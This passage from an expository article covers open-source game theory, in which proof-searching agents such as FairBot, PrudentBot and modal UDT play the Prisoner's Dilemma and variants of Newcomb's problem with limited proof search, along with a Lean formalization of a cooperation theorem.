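"Large enough" thus means larger than some k₂ that depends on the proof system, the encoding and φ. The theorem shows that k₂ exists but gives no value for it. *Math for AI safety* lists the size of k₂ as an open problem and suggests, as a first step, implementing the search in a weak proof system and tabulating the smallest k at which two given programs cooperate.

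*Math for AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found a gap in Critch's published proof while checking that problem, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026.

### A computer-checked version

In November 2026, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues published a computer-checked version of the simplest form of the theorem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Their proof system is PA with two added constants for "cooperate" and "defect", and they check everything in Lean 4. The code is about 159,000 lines long and builds on the logic library by Saitou and Noguchi. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove, and agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code.

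For this system, Duclaux and colleagues prove that the work needed to verify a proof is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the proof's length. They don't have to assume the stronger bound, that the work is proportional to length, because the argument only requires verifying proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any fixed power of log k is smaller than k once k is large enough. The k required may be very large. With logarithms to base 2, (log k)¹⁶ stays below k only from about k = 2¹⁰⁸, a 33-digit number, and the argument needs a somewhat higher power. The real threshold could be far lower, since the polynomial is only an upper bound on the work.

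The 2026 survey *Math for AI safety* discusses Löb's theorem in connection with FairBot. Neither it nor the 2026 paper by Duclaux and colleagues, who study programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, deals with modal UDT itself. Of the programs they study, the closest to modal UDT is Critch and colleagues' CIMCIC, which cooperates if and only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. This is Slepnev's one-action agent, a ↔ □(a → o), with a limit on proof length. But CIMCIC doesn't rank outcomes, so it cooperates with CooperateBot, whereas modal UDT defects.

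The level calculation doesn't work when proof searches are limited. Suppose FairBot plays the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. If both have oracles, the levels settle after one step, with FairBot defecting and the other program cooperating. Critch and colleagues left the version with limited searches as an open problem in 2022. Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system by a symmetry argument. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same exchange turns each program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it must defect while the other program cooperates, for every k.

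Other games are harder, because proving that a search fails can take more symbols than the search covers. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Since the proof system is sound, the search fails and the program defects, so any proof that it defects has more than k symbols.

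A limited PrudentBot runs into this problem when it plays itself. To cooperate, it has to prove that its opponent will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. The original PrudentBot used PA+1 for this, but a limited program can only use a higher limit. Whether a suitable proof fits within that limit depends on how many symbols it takes to prove "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". PA can prove this for each n by checking all the cases, but Duclaux and colleagues do not know whether about n symbols are enough. The limited PrudentBot cooperates with itself if it finds the proof it needs and defects otherwise.

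### Newcomb's problem with a limited search on one side

More computing power can make an agent worse off. Gary Drescher proposed the standard example, a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor". The agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor will do, so it concludes that its own choice cannot change the contents of the opaque box and takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this by general reasoning and leaves the opaque box empty.

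In 2015, LaVictoire gave a formal version of this problem and a matching case in which the agent succeeds. In each case, one side has the stronger axioms of ZFC, which proves that PA is sound, and the other has a longer search. The agent looks for the best payoff first, as modal UDT does. Omega fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
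|---|---|---|
| Agent searches | ZFC proofs of up to N symbols | all PA proofs |
| Omega searches | all PA proofs | ZFC proofs of up to N symbols |
| Agent takes | one box | both boxes |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Both results rely on the same lemma. Suppose ZFC has a short proof, of about log N symbols, that a program returning 1 or 2 halts within some number of steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof that the program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it does. If PA proves that the program returns 1, then it does, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. Conversely, if the program returns 1, PA can prove this by tracing the run. The trace may be very long, but the ZFC proof stays short because it only has to show that the trace exists.

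In the successful case, the lemma applies to the agent, whose search is limited. Let N be large.

1. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. So ZFC quickly proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000.
2. The agent first asks whether either action yields $1,001,000, and then whether taking both yields $1,000,000. A proof of any of these would contradict step 1 unless the agent avoided the action. But the agent would take the action, so ZFC would be inconsistent.
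3. The agent does find the proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000, and it takes one box.
4. Since the agent halts, PA proves that it takes one box. Omega finds this proof and fills the box.

If the roles are reversed, the lemma applies to Omega. ZFC has a short proof that whatever Omega does, PA proves that Omega does it.

1. Suppose Omega fills the box. PA then proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and the agent takes both.
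2. Suppose Omega leaves the box empty. PA then proves that taking both yields $1,000 and that taking one yields nothing. The agent again takes both.
3. ZFC can go through both cases in a short proof, so it proves that the agent takes both boxes. Omega finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

LaVictoire also described a version without limits on proof length, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, in which the agent is modal UDT itself. In place of PA with a long search, one side uses PA plus all true statements of the form "no number has this property", where a program can check the property. It also has a stronger oracle, for provability in this enlarged theory. The other side uses ZFC and an ordinary provability oracle. If modal UDT uses ZFC, it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. If it uses the enlarged theory instead, it takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

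One reader questioned whether taking both boxes is a mistake in the unsuccessful case. The agent uses PA, which cannot prove that Omega's theory, ZFC, is consistent. If ZFC were inconsistent, Omega's prediction would have nothing to do with what the agent does, so perhaps an agent that cannot rule this out is right to take both. The same reader still found it worrying that PA proves that taking one box yields nothing without also proving that it yields $1,000,000. It would be less troubling if PA proved both implications, or neither.

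The agent would miss out on the million even if it could prove more about ZFC. Suppose it searches all proofs in any sound theory that includes PA, even one that proves ZFC sound. Because Omega's search is limited, the agent can trace it within this theory and prove what is in the box. If the box were full, the agent would prove that taking both yields $1,001,000 and would take both, so Omega would have found a ZFC proof of a false statement. Since ZFC is sound, the box is empty, and the agent takes both for $1,000. The program "return 1", which proves nothing, gets the million from the same Omega.

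A shorter search helps the agent. When the agent succeeds, it has a general proof that Omega predicts correctly, but its search cannot contain a proof that the box is full. If it did, the agent would take both boxes.
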